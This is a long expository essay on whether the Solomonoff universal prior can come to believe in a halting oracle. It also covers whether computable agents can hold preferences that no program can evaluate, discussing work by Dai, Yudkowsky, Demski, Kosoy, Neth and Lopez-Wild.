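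Dai concludes from the story that the universal prior does not capture what we mean by learning from experience, since a person would eventually be convinced. Dai's later essay *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* adds that an agent built around this prior could never discover that the prior was wrong, though people apparently can.

But the AI's behaviour in the story does not follow from its prior. Suppose the scientists put a thousand programs to the box, which would take about six weeks. As we saw earlier, the thousand answers compress into ten bits. The reasoner could therefore describe the record of a thousand correct lamps in perhaps twenty or thirty bits plus a fixed overhead, whereas attributing it to luck would take a thousand bits. The AI would soon conclude that the box was an extremely fast ordinary computer, which runs each program for some enormous number of steps and lights the red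 lamp if the program is still running. It would expect the next lamp to be right, so it would have no reason to stop the sale.

The reasoner could never accept that the box will always be right. M gives an infinite sequence a positive probability only if some program prints that sequence, and no program prints the full list of halting answers.

Dai later collected these puzzles in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, and two of the replies there concern the story. One is that M assigns probabilities to strings of observations, not to claims such as "this is an oracle". The other is that the AI would learn to use the box. To predict when programs will stop, one can ask the aliens first, predict that any program that gets a red lamp will never stop, and guess as usual about the rest. That strategy is computable, so it has a weight, and if it keeps working, the AI's predictions will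 come to match it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about oracles in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagined a light in the sky that flashes the answers to halting problems, and argued that nobody could tell from watching it that the answers were true. A mind would have to be built to trust the light, and the light would have to happen to be correct. His argument seems right for programs that run forever without any proof that they do, but it goes too far for programs that halt, since we can run them and check.

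### Why a bigger prior does not help

An obvious repair is to base the prior on a more powerful computer, such as a Turing machine with a halting oracle. The AI could then believe the aliens, but it would give zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for machines with such oracles. Basing the prior on a machine with a stronger oracle would lead to the same problem one level higher.

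Dai had hoped to skip all these levels with a prior based on set theory. This prior measures an object's complexity by its descriptions in a formal language of set theory, whether or not any program can compute the object from them. If the language has n symbols, each description of length l adds n^−l to the object's weight. A halting oracle has a short description in this language, so it gets a fairly high weight.

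The set-theoretic measure fails because, as Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, no sufficiently expressive formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, it could also express a sentence that in effect means "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it wasn't. A richer language can define truth for the original language, but not for itself. So a device that correctly judged every statement of set theory would have no description in the language of set theory, and Dai's measure would give it zero. Dai thought such a device very unlikely but not impossible.

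Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, offered a more general argument. Berry's paradox concerns "the smallest integer not definable in under ten words", a phrase that seems to define that integer in nine words. Dai's version starts from any probability distribution P and takes the first object x, in some fixed order, whose probability under P is less than 1/3^^^3. (3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made up of about 7.6 trillion 3s.) That describes x in one line, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a much higher probability than P does. P is therefore not such a prior.

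Dai argued that a reasoner should care about x because we cannot be sure that physics rules out somebody building a device that finds x and gives it to us. Other people objected that the description of x includes a description of P, which might be very long. That is a fair objection to the simple version of the argument, but Dai has another version that avoids it. Let x_n be the first object to which P gives less than 1/3^^^n. Define a new distribution P′ that gives each x_n the probability 1/3^n and gives everything else what P does, scaled down so that the total is one. Then P′ gives x_2 a probability of 1/9, where P gave it less than one in 7.6 trillion, and for x_3 the ratio of P′ to P is already too large to write out. The ratios grow without limit, so there is no positive weight w for which P(x) ≥ w·P′(x) always holds. The length of P's description is fixed, so it does not affect this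 result.

For every prior P that we can define, we can define another prior P′ that P does not dominate, though defining P′ may require a language one level richer. When P is the universal prior, P′ is non-computable, so the result does not conflict with the dominance bound.

Yudkowsky doubted that this was a fault in theories of induction. In the replies to *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, he challenged Dai to name the set of languages meant by "any formal language", because a truth predicate for all of them together would not belong to any of them. According to another reply, the aliens' truth device was inconceivable because someone could ask it about its own answers. Dai pointed out that the device need only judge sentences in one fixed language, which may be less expressive than the language needed to describe the device's world. Dai wanted either a method that gives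 every such device a nonzero probability or a principled reason for giving some of them zero, and nobody supplied either.

### Beating every computable rival

In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky's main reply was that the universal prior does not assume a computable universe. It is meant to do at least as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, up to a constant. If a person's thoughts about oracles are computable, they already have some weight in the prior, however strange the world they describe.

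Abram Demski, who had wanted a prior that would openly recognise a halting oracle given enough evidence, answered that some non-computable distributions dominate the universal prior. No program can approach one of these, from Jürgen Schmidhuber, even in the limit, but a program could approach part of it by proving things about as many cases as it can. Demski conceded that any approximation a computer could run would itself be computable, so the dominance bound would cover it.

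Dai agreed that a computable person could not beat the prior at prediction, and asked about decisions. A being with a hypercomputer could watch the universal predictor and, after each prediction, supply the symbol to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. The predictor would be wrong every time. A player who always guesses "0" would be right whenever the predictor predicts "1". That must happen infinitely often, because if the predictor chose "0" in every round from some point on, the data would be all 1s from then on, and the predictor would eventually switch to "1".

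Yudkowsky replied that log loss is the proper measure here. Suppose that one hypothesis in the prior treats every symbol as a fair coin toss, and has weight 2^−100. After a million rounds, this coin model has lost exactly a million bits, so the universal predictor has lost at most 1,000,100. But the predictor favoured the wrong symbol each time, so it lost at least one bit per round, and its overconfidence can have added at most 100 bits in total. It loses 1.32 bits in a round where it gives the wrong symbol a probability of 60%, so there can be at most 310 such rounds. At 51% it loses 1.029 bits, which allows about 3,400 rounds. Its probabilities must therefore approach 50% fast enough that, even after favouring the wrong symbol a million times in a row, it has lost at most 100 bits more than the coin model.

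If each correct guess pays a dollar, however, the universal predictor wins nothing in a million rounds, while someone who guesses by tossing a coin wins about half a million dollars. The dominance bound limits how bad the predictor's probabilities can be, but the predictor has to pick one symbol even when it favors that symbol by only 50.0001%, and the being exploits that. The guarantee about wrong guesses rules this out, but it holds only in computable worlds. Yudkowsky still objected that the example needs an opponent strictly cleverer than the player, and he asked for a more natural example.

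### A bet on the Busy Beaver numbers

Dai's answer was a game with no opponent, in which a player bets on the symbols of a fixed sequence. The sequence consists of BB(1) 1s and a 0, BB(2) 1s and a 0, BB(4) 1s and a 0, and so on, with the number of states doubling each time. It begins with a single 1, a 0, six 1s, a 0, 107 1s and a 0, followed by a run of BB(8) 1s, whose length nobody knows. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays a dollar if the next symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2^−100 dollars whatever the next symbol is.

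A person who knows how the sequence works will bet on 1 in every round after the first few. Another 0 is certain to come, but no computable method can predict when, and betting on 0 until it arrives would mean giving up BB(2^n)/2^100 dollars to win one. The universal predictor bets on 0 whenever it gives 0 a probability above 2^−100. Dai argues that after each run it will do so in rounds that are easy to describe given the sequence so far, such as the one at twice the length of the last run, and that it will lose all these bets. When the 0 does arrive, no short program could have picked out that round, so the predictor has bet on 1. Dai concludes that the predictor falls behind the person without limit.

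However, the predictor gives up only 2^−100 dollars each time it wrongly bets on 0. It makes that bet only when it gives 0 a probability of more than 2^−100, so the 1 that follows adds more than 2^−100 bits to its log loss. Its total loss in dollars is therefore smaller than its total log loss in bits, which can't exceed the length of any program that prints the sequence so far. At the end of the run of BB(1,024) 1s, a program can print the sequence up to that point from the rule table of the record-holding machine with 1,024 states, which takes about 25,000 bits. So the predictor has lost less than about $25,000, plus a fixed overhead. By then, someone who always bet on 1 has won BB(1,024)/2^100 dollars, and BB(1,024) is larger than BB(748), whose value the ZF axioms can't determine. As a share of those winnings, the predictor's loss shrinks faster than any computable function.

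The argument that the losses never end also has a gap. Dai assumes that a continuation keeps a probability above 2^−100 if a short program could produce it from the record so far. This assumption fails for the row of 0s. "Now print a 1" is always a short instruction, but its probability falls towards zero because a program must also specify when to carry it out. Likewise, a program that follows the Busy Beaver record for n runs and then departs from it must encode n, which takes more than 100 bits for all but finitely many values of n. Dai's conclusion may still be true, since a program that contains a table with 2^n states already contains n, but the argument as posted does not establish it. The game against the hypercomputer is firmer proof that the prior can lose without limit.

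Dai foresaw the complaint that the losing bets are too rare, and suggested a sequence that grows more slowly. Each new number is the smallest one that no program of up to 100 bits can produce from the numbers before it. Each number exceeds the one before it by at most 2^101, so the bad bets could be a steady share of all bets. But the sequence is defined by program lengths, which the predictor also uses to assign its probabilities, so it is hard to see the sequence as more natural than the hostile being.

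### Choosing without computing

An agent can prove that one action has a higher expected utility than another without being able to compute either value. This is the part of Dai's case that matters most for computable agents, and it does not depend on the betting game.

Suppose a ticket costs one dollar and pays BB(101) dollars with probability 1/BB(100). Its expected value is BB(101)/BB(100) dollars. Nobody can write down either number, but we can easily prove that BB(101) is larger. If we change the record-holding 100-state machine so that it enters a new state instead of halting, and halts one step later, we get a 101-state machine that runs for more than BB(100) steps. The ticket is therefore worth more than a dollar, and a program that searches through proofs can find this out and buy it.

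In general, the agent has a definition of a probability distribution that it may not be able to compute. It looks for a proof that action A has greater expected utility than action B under that distribution, and does A if it finds one. The agent is still an ordinary program, even when the quantities it reasons about are non-computable.

Yudkowsky did not see how this could help, because the prior already contains every computable and consistent way of assigning probabilities. Demski suggested thinking of the agent's beliefs as incompletely specified, since its logic can prove only some facts about the probabilities. Dai preferred to say that the distribution is fully specified but the agent can't compute it, and that "1/BB(100)" states a belief as well as a decimal does.

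The dominance bound still applies to a rival that uses a single number like BB(100), because some program prints that number and so the rival has a weight like any other. The bound stops applying only if the agent's beliefs draw on the whole Busy Beaver function, or on something else that no program can produce. But an agent with such beliefs could not announce its probabilities as numerals round after round, so it could not win at log loss anyway. It might gain when choosing between bets, because then it only needs to know which bet is better.

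Dai admitted that the agent will sometimes be unable to prove that either of two actions is better. It would then need a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai did not have. Schmidhuber had already designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Dai objected that people also make changes that are only likely to be improvements, and that the Gödel machine's assumptions about its environment are fixed in advance. If no formal prior is fully general, those assumptions will leave something out.

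### Hypotheses as ways of reasoning

Some later defenders of the universal prior have developed Yudkowsky's reply. They say we should think of the programs in the prior as methods of prediction rather than descriptions of the universe. These methods have to be computable, whether or not the universe is. Some of the programs might contain whole simulated reasoners. If a person believes that a signal from space is a halting oracle and predicts well as a result, a program that reasons as the person does will also gain weight.

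Suppose two orbs display the digits of Omega, and the second always shows each digit just after the first. No program can predict the first orb much better than chance, so the reasoner's prediction loss on it stays at about one bit per digit forever. But "the second orb copies the first" is a very short rule, so after a few digits the loss on the second orb is almost zero. The reasoner has learned to use one non-computable thing to predict another. The same would be true of a person who built a hypercomputer and consulted it, a case that had worried Dai. As long as the hypercomputer's answers are among the observations, the reasoner already gives some weight to every computable rule for using them.

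Critics reply that this defends the prior's predictions but gives up the idea that it has beliefs about the world. A person can say "suppose the world is non-computable" and think about what would follow. The programs in the prior consist of instructions such as "add 1 to this register", which do not describe the outside world. If a program rounds its numbers to twenty digits, nothing in it shows whether the real quantity has twenty digits or infinitely many. The critics also note that the guarantee is relative, so if computable reasoning is hopeless in some world, the universal prior may be hopeless there too. In a world with non-computable physics, we also could not assume that human reasoning was computable.

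The two sides are largely answering different questions. The defence works if the aim is to predict observations, since no computable reasoner can do better by more than a constant. It doesn't help an agent that cares about something it will never observe, such as whether a program whose lamp is red really runs for ever. Such an agent needs a hypothesis about the box itself.

### What a computable agent can adopt

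The defence also compares computable agents with an ideal that none of them can reach. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that this comparison is a problem. The universal prior depends on which universal computer we choose, and an odd enough choice makes odd hypotheses simple. Supporters of the prior reply that the choice eventually stops mattering, because any two universal priors dominate each other and so almost surely converge as the data accumulate. They answer the objection that the prior is non-computable by saying that we can use computable approximations.

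Neth argues that these answers are incompatible. Any computable distribution p gives probability zero to some computable sequence, the one that is always the opposite of what p predicts. This is Hilary Putnam's argument from 1963, the same one that showed M to be non-computable. A different approximation, p′, may give that sequence a positive probability. Then p and p′ differ on which sequences are possible, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart that in such cases at least one of the two must give positive probability to the same evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement. We could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would assume more about the world than that it is computable, which the universal prior was meant to avoid.

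A supporter could say that M is the agent's real prior and that the approximations are tools for estimating it. Neth accepts that this would escape the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can have a non-computable prior, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable one. Dai's idea of proving comparisons partly answers this doubt. The definition of M fits on one line, so an agent can represent it, and it can act on whatever it can prove about expected utilities under M. It is less clear how far this counts as having M as a prior, because the agent would probably find no proof in most practical decisions.

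The same approach lets a computable agent believe in the aliens' box. Suppose the agent states its hypotheses in the language of arithmetic and gives weight 2^−50 to "the green lamp lights for exactly those programs that halt". The agent cannot compute what this hypothesis predicts for every program, but it can test the hypothesis on programs whose behaviour it can establish. If the box is right about 200 of these, and the alternative is that the lamps light at random, the odds move from about 2^50 to 1 against the hypothesis to about 2^150 to 1 in its favour.

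An ordinary computer that runs each program for at most 3^^^3 steps would pass the same tests as a halting oracle. Which of the two an agent finds more likely depends on its prior. The universal prior includes the fast computer but excludes the oracle. In the language of arithmetic, the oracle's lamp lights if the program halts at some step, and the fast computer's lamp lights if the program halts at some step before 3^^^3. The second description is longer, so an agent that prefers short descriptions in that language will think the oracle more likely.

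## Whether a computable agent can have preferences that no program can evaluate

An agent that can state the hypothesis that the aliens' box is a halting oracle can also have wishes about the programs it gives the box. It might want one of them to run forever, not just want to see a red lamp. One objection is that a program cannot really have such a wish, because no program can check in every case whether the wish has come true. Abram Demski, who took part in the discussion of Dai's priors, had heard a similar objection from another researcher and answered it in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020).

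### From a computable mind to a computable utility function

A utility function assigns every possible world a number, with higher numbers for better worlds. The argument that a computable agent must have a computable utility function has four premises:

1. A Turing machine could produce all of the agent's choices.
2. The agent chooses by comparing expected utilities, and an expected utility is an average over complete worlds, weighted by how probable each one is.
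3. To take this average, the agent must be able to work out the utility of any world from a full description of it.
4. Whatever a program can work out is computable.

The first and last premises are true by definition, so the argument depends on the other two. The third is easiest to believe if we picture the utility function as a sealed module that the agent applies to each candidate world in turn, keeping the one with the highest utility.

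Commenters on Demski's essay pointed out that we seldom choose this way. A general who wants to win a war can't calculate the probability of victory from everything she knows, but she can tell that holding a certain bridge makes it more likely. And, as with the Busy Beaver ticket, an agent can sometimes prove that one act is better than another without computing the value of either. Demski replied that the premise is harder to avoid than this suggests. A program like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, also acts on rough estimates, but it learns them from feedback, which requires somebody to score finished games. So an agent that never evaluates whole worlds when it chooses might still have to evaluate them in order to learn. This argument seems too weak to me, because nobody sees all of an infinite history. An agent in an infinite world has to learn from something else, whether or not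 its utility function is computable.

Demski uses "reductive utility" to name a view with three parts: an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, its preferences are a function from those configurations to numbers, and this function is computable. He rejects all three. He had never seen the view set out and defended in writing, though he thought many people assumed a good part of it.

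### Why a computable utility function is continuous

We can write the history of a world as an endless string ω of 0s and 1s, where each digit settles one basic fact. A utility function U is computable if some program, given ω on its tape and any positive fraction ε, prints a number within ε of U(ω) and stops. The program only has to approximate U(ω) because the exact value may have infinitely many digits.

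By the time it stops, the program has read only finitely many digits of ω, say the first n. It would have done exactly the same on any other history ω′ that begins with those n digits. The number it prints must therefore be within ε of both utilities, so

|U(ω) − U(ω′)| ≤ 2ε.

This makes U continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough have utilities as close together as we like. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2026), the philosopher Josiah Lopez-Wild gives the same explanation of why computable functions in general are continuous.

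Suppose that each digit records whether a day was good (1) or bad (0), and that a good day t adds 2^−t to the utility of the history. A program then needs to read only the first ten digits to compute the utility to within 1/1,024. For every computable utility function on these histories, and any ε, there is similarly a single n such that the digits after the nth cannot change the utility of any history by more than 2ε. Otherwise a program computing the utility to within ε would have to read further and further into some histories, and by König's lemma there would be a history that kept it reading for ever. So a computable utility function must eventually discount late digits. It must also have an upper limit, which rules out the St Petersburg game, where the prize doubles with every toss until a coin lands heads and the expected prize is infinite.

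### The button

Demski's main example is a button that the agent may press on any day. The history is worth 10 if the agent ever presses it and −10 if it never does. This is a version of the procrastination paradox, so called because on any given day the agent loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow.

Let a 1 in the string mark a press, and suppose a program could compute this utility to within 1. Given the history in which nobody ever presses, 0000…, it must print a number between −11 and −9 after reading some finite number of 0s, say a thousand. It then prints the same number for the history in which the first press comes on day 1,001, but the correct utility there is 10, so no such program exists.

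A halting oracle, the box with two lamps, helps evaluate the utility only if the history is given as a program that generates it. We can then ask the box about a second program, which runs the first and stops when it sees a press. An ordinary computer would have to solve the halting problem to evaluate the utility from such a program. If the history is given as an endless string of digits, the box doesn't help, because nobody can type the whole string into it, and a program with access to the box still reads only finitely many digits. In both versions the utility is limit-computable, since a program can guess −10 and switch to 10 if it finds a press.

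One commenter objected that Demski had chosen a bad description of the world. If we recognise only two outcomes, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed", a two-line program computes the utility. Demski answered that the agent sees the button one day at a time, so its model of the world must include days. I think the commenter is right that the utility becomes computable, but the difficulty moves to working out how likely each outcome is, and no finite run of days without a press settles which one the agent is in.

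Defenders of computable utility can also count the result in their favor, since their view rules out a preference that leads to paradox. But some less artificial preferences have the same structure. No finite stretch of history can confirm that life will never die out, yet somebody can want that. Another commenter imagined living in Conway's Game of Life, where some distant pattern might one day destroy everything alive, and preferring universes without such a pattern. This commenter added that computable preferences would be easier to satisfy, but that this is no evidence that our preferences are computable.

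### Expectations instead of evaluations

In reply to the argument, Demski says that an agent needs expected utilities for the situations it might be in and a way to revise them as it learns more, but doesn't need the utility of any complete world.

Suppose the agent starts with a 0.1 chance that it will never press the button, and spreads the remaining 0.9 over the days, giving day t a chance of 0.9 × 2^−t. After n days without a press, the chance that the press is still to come has shrunk to 0.9 × 2^−n, while the 0.1 for never pressing is unchanged. Rescaling the two so that they add up to one gives an expected utility of

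10 × (0.9 × 2^−n − 0.1) / (0.9 × 2^−n + 0.1).

| Days without a press | Chance of never pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8 |
| 1 | 18% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.59 |
| 5 | 78% | −5.6 |
| 10 | 99% | −9.8 |

A very short program can compute this table, although no program can compute the utility function behind it. The entries are also consistent with each other. At the start, the agent gives a 45% chance to a press on day 1, which is worth 10, and a 55% chance to no press that day, which leaves it with about 6.4. The weighted average is 8.

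An agent with these preferences would press the button at once, because pressing guarantees 10 and waiting risks −10. It could work this out without the table. Demski offers the example only to show that an agent can coherently update a discontinuous preference, and says it does not solve the procrastination paradox.

For a general theory, Demski turns to work from the 1960s by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) contrasts their framework with Leonard Savage's older one, which requires the agent to rank every way of attaching consequences to states of the world. Savage's agent must have an opinion about an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, even if she thinks no such act is possible. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the agent has beliefs and preferences about propositions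 that she thinks might be true, including propositions about what she herself will do. Each has a probability P and a desirability U. If X and Y can't both be true, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

So if she prefers one museum to another, she values the prospect of visiting one or the other at somewhere between the values of the two visits, closer to that of the visit she thinks is more likely.

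Nothing here requires a complete world. Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition, however detailed, can be divided further. "The button is never pressed" is one proposition with a desirability of −10, and the agent doesn't have to build it up from infinitely many days. This removes the second premise of the original argument, and therefore the third.

Demski also drops countable additivity, the rule of ordinary probability theory that would make the chance of a press on some day equal the infinite sum of the chances for each day. He says an agent that handles only finitely many beliefs at a time couldn't enforce this rule. But a theorem by Lopez-Wild seems to forbid dropping it, because no computable probability can obey the addition rule for finite collections of events and break it for infinite ones. For example, suppose a lottery over days gives each single day probability 0 but gives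 "some day" probability 1. A program that receives an event as an endless list of days has to start giving its answer after reading, say, a thousand of them. The answer should be 0 if the event contains no further days and 1 if it contains all the rest, but the days read so far don't determine which.

However, the theorem depends on events arriving in this form. A program that stores "some day or other" as a sentence can look up the number 1 next to it. Demski's propositions are sentences, so the theorem doesn't rule out his proposal. (The probabilities in the table obey the stronger rule anyway.)

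### Kosoy's objections

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, agrees with Demski that an agent that cares about people shouldn't have to redefine its preferences whenever physicists discover a smaller particle. But she thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework gives at best a hint of how to avoid this. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and it would include theorems about how such an agent ought to act. She also thinks we can solve the problem without giving up utility functions, since her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps them.

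She is also unconvinced that anyone needs non-computable utility functions. Theorists don't yet understand rational agents with computable ones, and she would rather understand the simplest interesting case before generalising. Demski wants to generalise because he doesn't want a theory of rationality to exclude preferences that people may have.

Another objection is that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no best policy. Suppose that pressing a button on day t has utility 10 − 2^−t and never pressing it has utility −10. Whatever day the agent picks, the next day would be slightly better, but never pressing is the worst choice. If the utility function were continuous, never pressing would have utility 10, the limit of the other utilities, and would be the best policy. Demski accepts that there may be no optimum and suggests aiming for a bound on how much the agent loses.

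Kosoy's most important objection is to the claim that expectations remain computable when utilities do not. She asks how often that happens, and gives a case in which it fails. At the beginning of time, coin tosses determine a program for a universal computer. On day n a mechanism presses the button if and only if the program halts after exactly n steps. Anyone can compute the chance of a press within the first n days, by running every program for n steps. But the chance that a press ever comes is Omega, the halting probability, so the expected utility is

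20Ω − 10,

which no program can compute. Observation doesn't cure this. Write Ω_n for the part of Omega that comes from programs halting within n steps, which is computable. After n days without a press, the chance of an eventual press is (Ω − Ω_n)/(1 − Ω_n), and a program that could compute that number could recover Omega from it. So every entry in the agent's table is non-computable.

Demski's example avoided this problem by stating that the chance of never pressing was 0.1. Kosoy's agent has to derive that chance from the rest of its beliefs, and no program can determine how close its running total is to the final sum. This problem can't arise if the utility function is computable. The first n digits of a history then fix its utility to within 2ε, so a program can estimate the expectation by averaging over finitely many beginnings. Lopez-Wild cites a general theorem to this effect by Mathieu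 Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas. Someone who accepts discontinuous preferences therefore gives up the guarantee that computable beliefs always yield computable expectations.

I don't think it follows that the agent lacks the preference. Suppose it can either keep its stake in Kosoy's button or swap it for a sure payment of c. It only needs to know whether 20Ω − 10 is greater than c. If the button is worth more than c, the agent will eventually find out, because a program can approximate Omega from below. If the button is worth less, the agent needs a proof, and there may not be one. But for the machine for which Calude and his colleagues found the first 64 digits of Omega, those digits settle the choice for every c outside a range about a billionth of a billionth of a unit wide, so the agent will choose correctly in almost every case it is likely to meet. Kosoy's example does refute the idea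 that an agent with non-computable utilities can always have exact expectations, and any theory that relies on Demski's reply has to allow for approximate or incomplete ones.

### When the outcome is a program

Another argument in the comments on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* considers an agent who is outside a universe and chooses which program the universe will run. The agent wants to rank programs by what they do, so two programs that behave identically should get the same utility. A generalisation of a theorem Henry Rice proved in the 1950s shows that if the ranking is also computable, the agent must be indifferent between all programs.

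To see why, suppose that a computable ranking V gives utility a to programs that loop for ever without printing anything, and a different utility b to some program M. Take any program p, and write a new program that first runs p without printing anything, then does whatever M does. If p never stops, the new program behaves like an empty loop and has utility a. If p stops, it behaves like M and has utility b. We could therefore determine whether p stops by computing the new program's utility to within less than half the difference between a and b. No program can do that for every p, so a and b can't differ.

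The commenters disagreed about which step from a program to its utility is non-computable. The first step is to find out what the program leads to, and the second is to judge how good that is. One commenter thought the second step was computable and the first was not, just as a Go player can easily see who has won a finished game but may not know which move wins from the current position. On this view, an agent can have a simple utility function over outcomes, one of which is "runs for ever". The other commenter thought that running a program is the most computable thing there is, and that "runs for ever" should count as a limit of partial information rather than as an outcome in its own right. The utility function would then have to be continuous again.

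As with the two-outcome description of the button, we can choose where the non-computability appears. If an agent's outcomes can include "never", its utility function can be trivial to compute, and the non-computability is in the link between its acts and their outcomes. The theorem allows either description. Both include a preference about programs that no program can evaluate, so a defender of computable utility has to deny that the agent can have it. We could also avoid the theorem by considering only programs that are certain to keep printing, since a discounted sum of their output is computable, but no program can check in general whether another program belongs to that class.

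### An agent that puts it off for ever

Demski prefers logical induction to the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent hasn't yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which programs buy and sell shares in each statement, and the price of a share is the agent's current probability for that statement. The agent may change its prices in any way that doesn't let a simple trading strategy make unlimited money from it at limited risk.

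The traders can also bet on utility. The agent's expected utility is then the price of a share whose payout depends on how good the world turns out to be. These shares might never pay anything, in which case their price behaves like that of a collector's item, but the market still pushes the agent's expectations toward consistency with each other. This approach has no utility function, so the question of whether the agent can compute one doesn't arise.

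This kind of agent can handle the original button, where any doubt about the future is a reason to press now. But if there is some advantage in waiting, it might wait forever. Each day it could wrongly believe that it will press the button later. Logical induction does not guarantee that beliefs about such questions, or about which programs halt, become correct. The agent's belief is even consistent, because no contradiction follows from saying that a press comes on some day but not on day 1, day 2 or any other day one can name. Logicians interpret the missing day as a "nonstandard" number larger than all the ordinary ones. Demski admits that people who had built such a system might strongly object to this behaviour, and he counts preventing it as a problem of AI alignment.

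### Lopez-Wild's theorem

Economists usually derive an agent's utility function from its choices, instead of starting with the utility function as we have so far. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey certain axioms, then the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and its preferences must not form a cycle. If it likes Q at least as much as P, it must also like a mixture of Q and R at least as much as the same mixture of P and R. And no gamble may be infinitely better or worse than another.

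Their theorem guarantees that the utility function exists but doesn't generally provide a way to calculate it. Josiah Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, which appeared in the journal *Synthese* in 2025, supplies one under stronger assumptions. The outcomes must form a space whose points a program can approximate from a list of simple ones, as it can approximate real numbers by fractions. Endless strings of 0s and 1s qualify. A simple gamble is one with finitely many simple outcomes and fractional probabilities. The agent's preferences must obey the usual axioms and two further conditions:

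- They are continuous, so that if the agent strictly prefers one gamble to another, it also does so after any small enough change to either.
- Given any simple gamble, one program can list everything the agent strictly prefers to it, and another can list everything the agent likes strictly less.

Then the agent maximises the expected value of a computable, continuous utility function, which a program can calculate by consulting the agent's preferences.

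The program can estimate a gamble's utility by comparing it with mixtures of two simple gambles, R and S, where S is the better one. R is assigned utility 0 and S utility 1, so a mixture that gives S with probability q, and R otherwise, has utility exactly q. If the lists eventually place a gamble above the 59% mixture and below the 60% one, its utility is between 0.59 and 0.60, and finer mixtures narrow the range. The program never has to confirm exact indifference, which might never be apparent from the lists. The original proof relies on exact indifference but gives no way to find the mixture where it occurs.

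The theorem doesn't show that a computable agent must have a computable utility function, because it assumes continuity, which preferences about the button violate. Pressing on day n is better, for every n, than a coin toss between pressing today and never pressing, which is worth 0. But as n grows, the history gets closer and closer to the one with no press at all, which is worse than the coin toss. Lopez-Wild also defines a computable agent as one whose probability and utility functions are computable. That definition makes the original argument's conclusion true automatically, but the conclusion doesn't follow for an agent whose choices a Turing machine could produce.

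Computable choices can reveal a preference that no program can evaluate in general. For example, a program can use the button's rule to rank all simple gambles over histories that have finitely many presses, each described in a finite way, such as "a press on day 5 and on no other day". It only has to look for a press in each description. Its rankings obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the only utility function that fits them, apart from changes of scale and zero point, gives 10 for any press and −10 for none. That function is computable on these finite descriptions, but it has no continuous extension to all endless histories, and therefore no computable one.

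Lopez-Wild's theorem covers more than simple gambles because economists need others, such as those with normally distributed payoffs. He also proves a partial converse. On spaces that are compact in a computable sense, including the space of infinite binary strings, an agent that maximises a computable, continuous utility function satisfies all his assumptions. Whether the converse holds more widely is an open question.

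Other results show that computable preferences do not always have a computable utility function. Bridges and Richman's *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (1991) gives a counterexample to the computable form of Gérard Debreu's result that suitable continuous preferences have a utility function. However, *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (1996) obtains a computable utility function for consumers choosing quantities of goods.

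The theorem's relevance to people is limited in other ways. Its agent has a preference between any two gambles, and many decision theorists doubt that people do. Its gambles have known chances, unlike elections or stock markets, although Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* gives a companion result that derives numerical probabilities from judgements about which events are more likely. The theorem sets no limit on how long the calculation may take. To use the theorem, a scientist would also need unlimited access to her subject's preferences, but in practice she will have only a finite record of choices, which always fits some computable utility functions and some non-computable ones.

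### What makes it the agent's preference

Whether the button agent really has a non-computable preference depends partly on what preferences are. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introduction to decision theory, recounts that some theorists influenced by positivism wanted to rid science of hidden mental quantities. Frank Ramsey had pointed out in 1926 that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal much more about its utilities than a ranking of outcomes does. A behaviourist, in Lopez-Wild's sense, thinks that having a utility function is just choosing as if one were maximising it, so the function needn't exist anywhere in the agent's head. A mentalist thinks that utilities are real psychological states that help to explain the agent's choices.

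The original argument relies mostly on one kind of mentalism, which treats the utility function as a working part of the agent's brain, so a program must be able to run it. A behaviourist has no reason to accept that premise, because on the behaviourist view the agent doesn't consult the function. But a behaviourist may reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. The agent that puts off pressing the button for ever always acts in a way that fits a computable preference for waiting. If only actual behaviour counts, the agent has no further wish that it is failing to satisfy.

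Behaviourists usually count the choices an agent would make as well as the ones it makes. We could offer this agent a choice between pressing the button now and a guarantee that it never will, with all the advantages of waiting included. If it presses, it doesn't simply like waiting. We could also test whether it has a particular deadline by offering it a guaranteed press one day after that deadline. Tests like these can rule out any particular computable alternative, but no finite number of them can rule out every such alternative.

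The wish that a given program run for ever is harder to account for in this way. Suppose the agent must choose between a prize it gets only if program p never stops and half that prize for certain. Someone who had the wish and knew all the facts would take the gamble exactly when p never stops, and no computable agent can do this for every p. A behaviourist then has to explain the agent's errors by its beliefs about p, but the theorem about known chances doesn't cover such beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue more generally, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, that such theorems can't establish what utilities and degrees of belief are.

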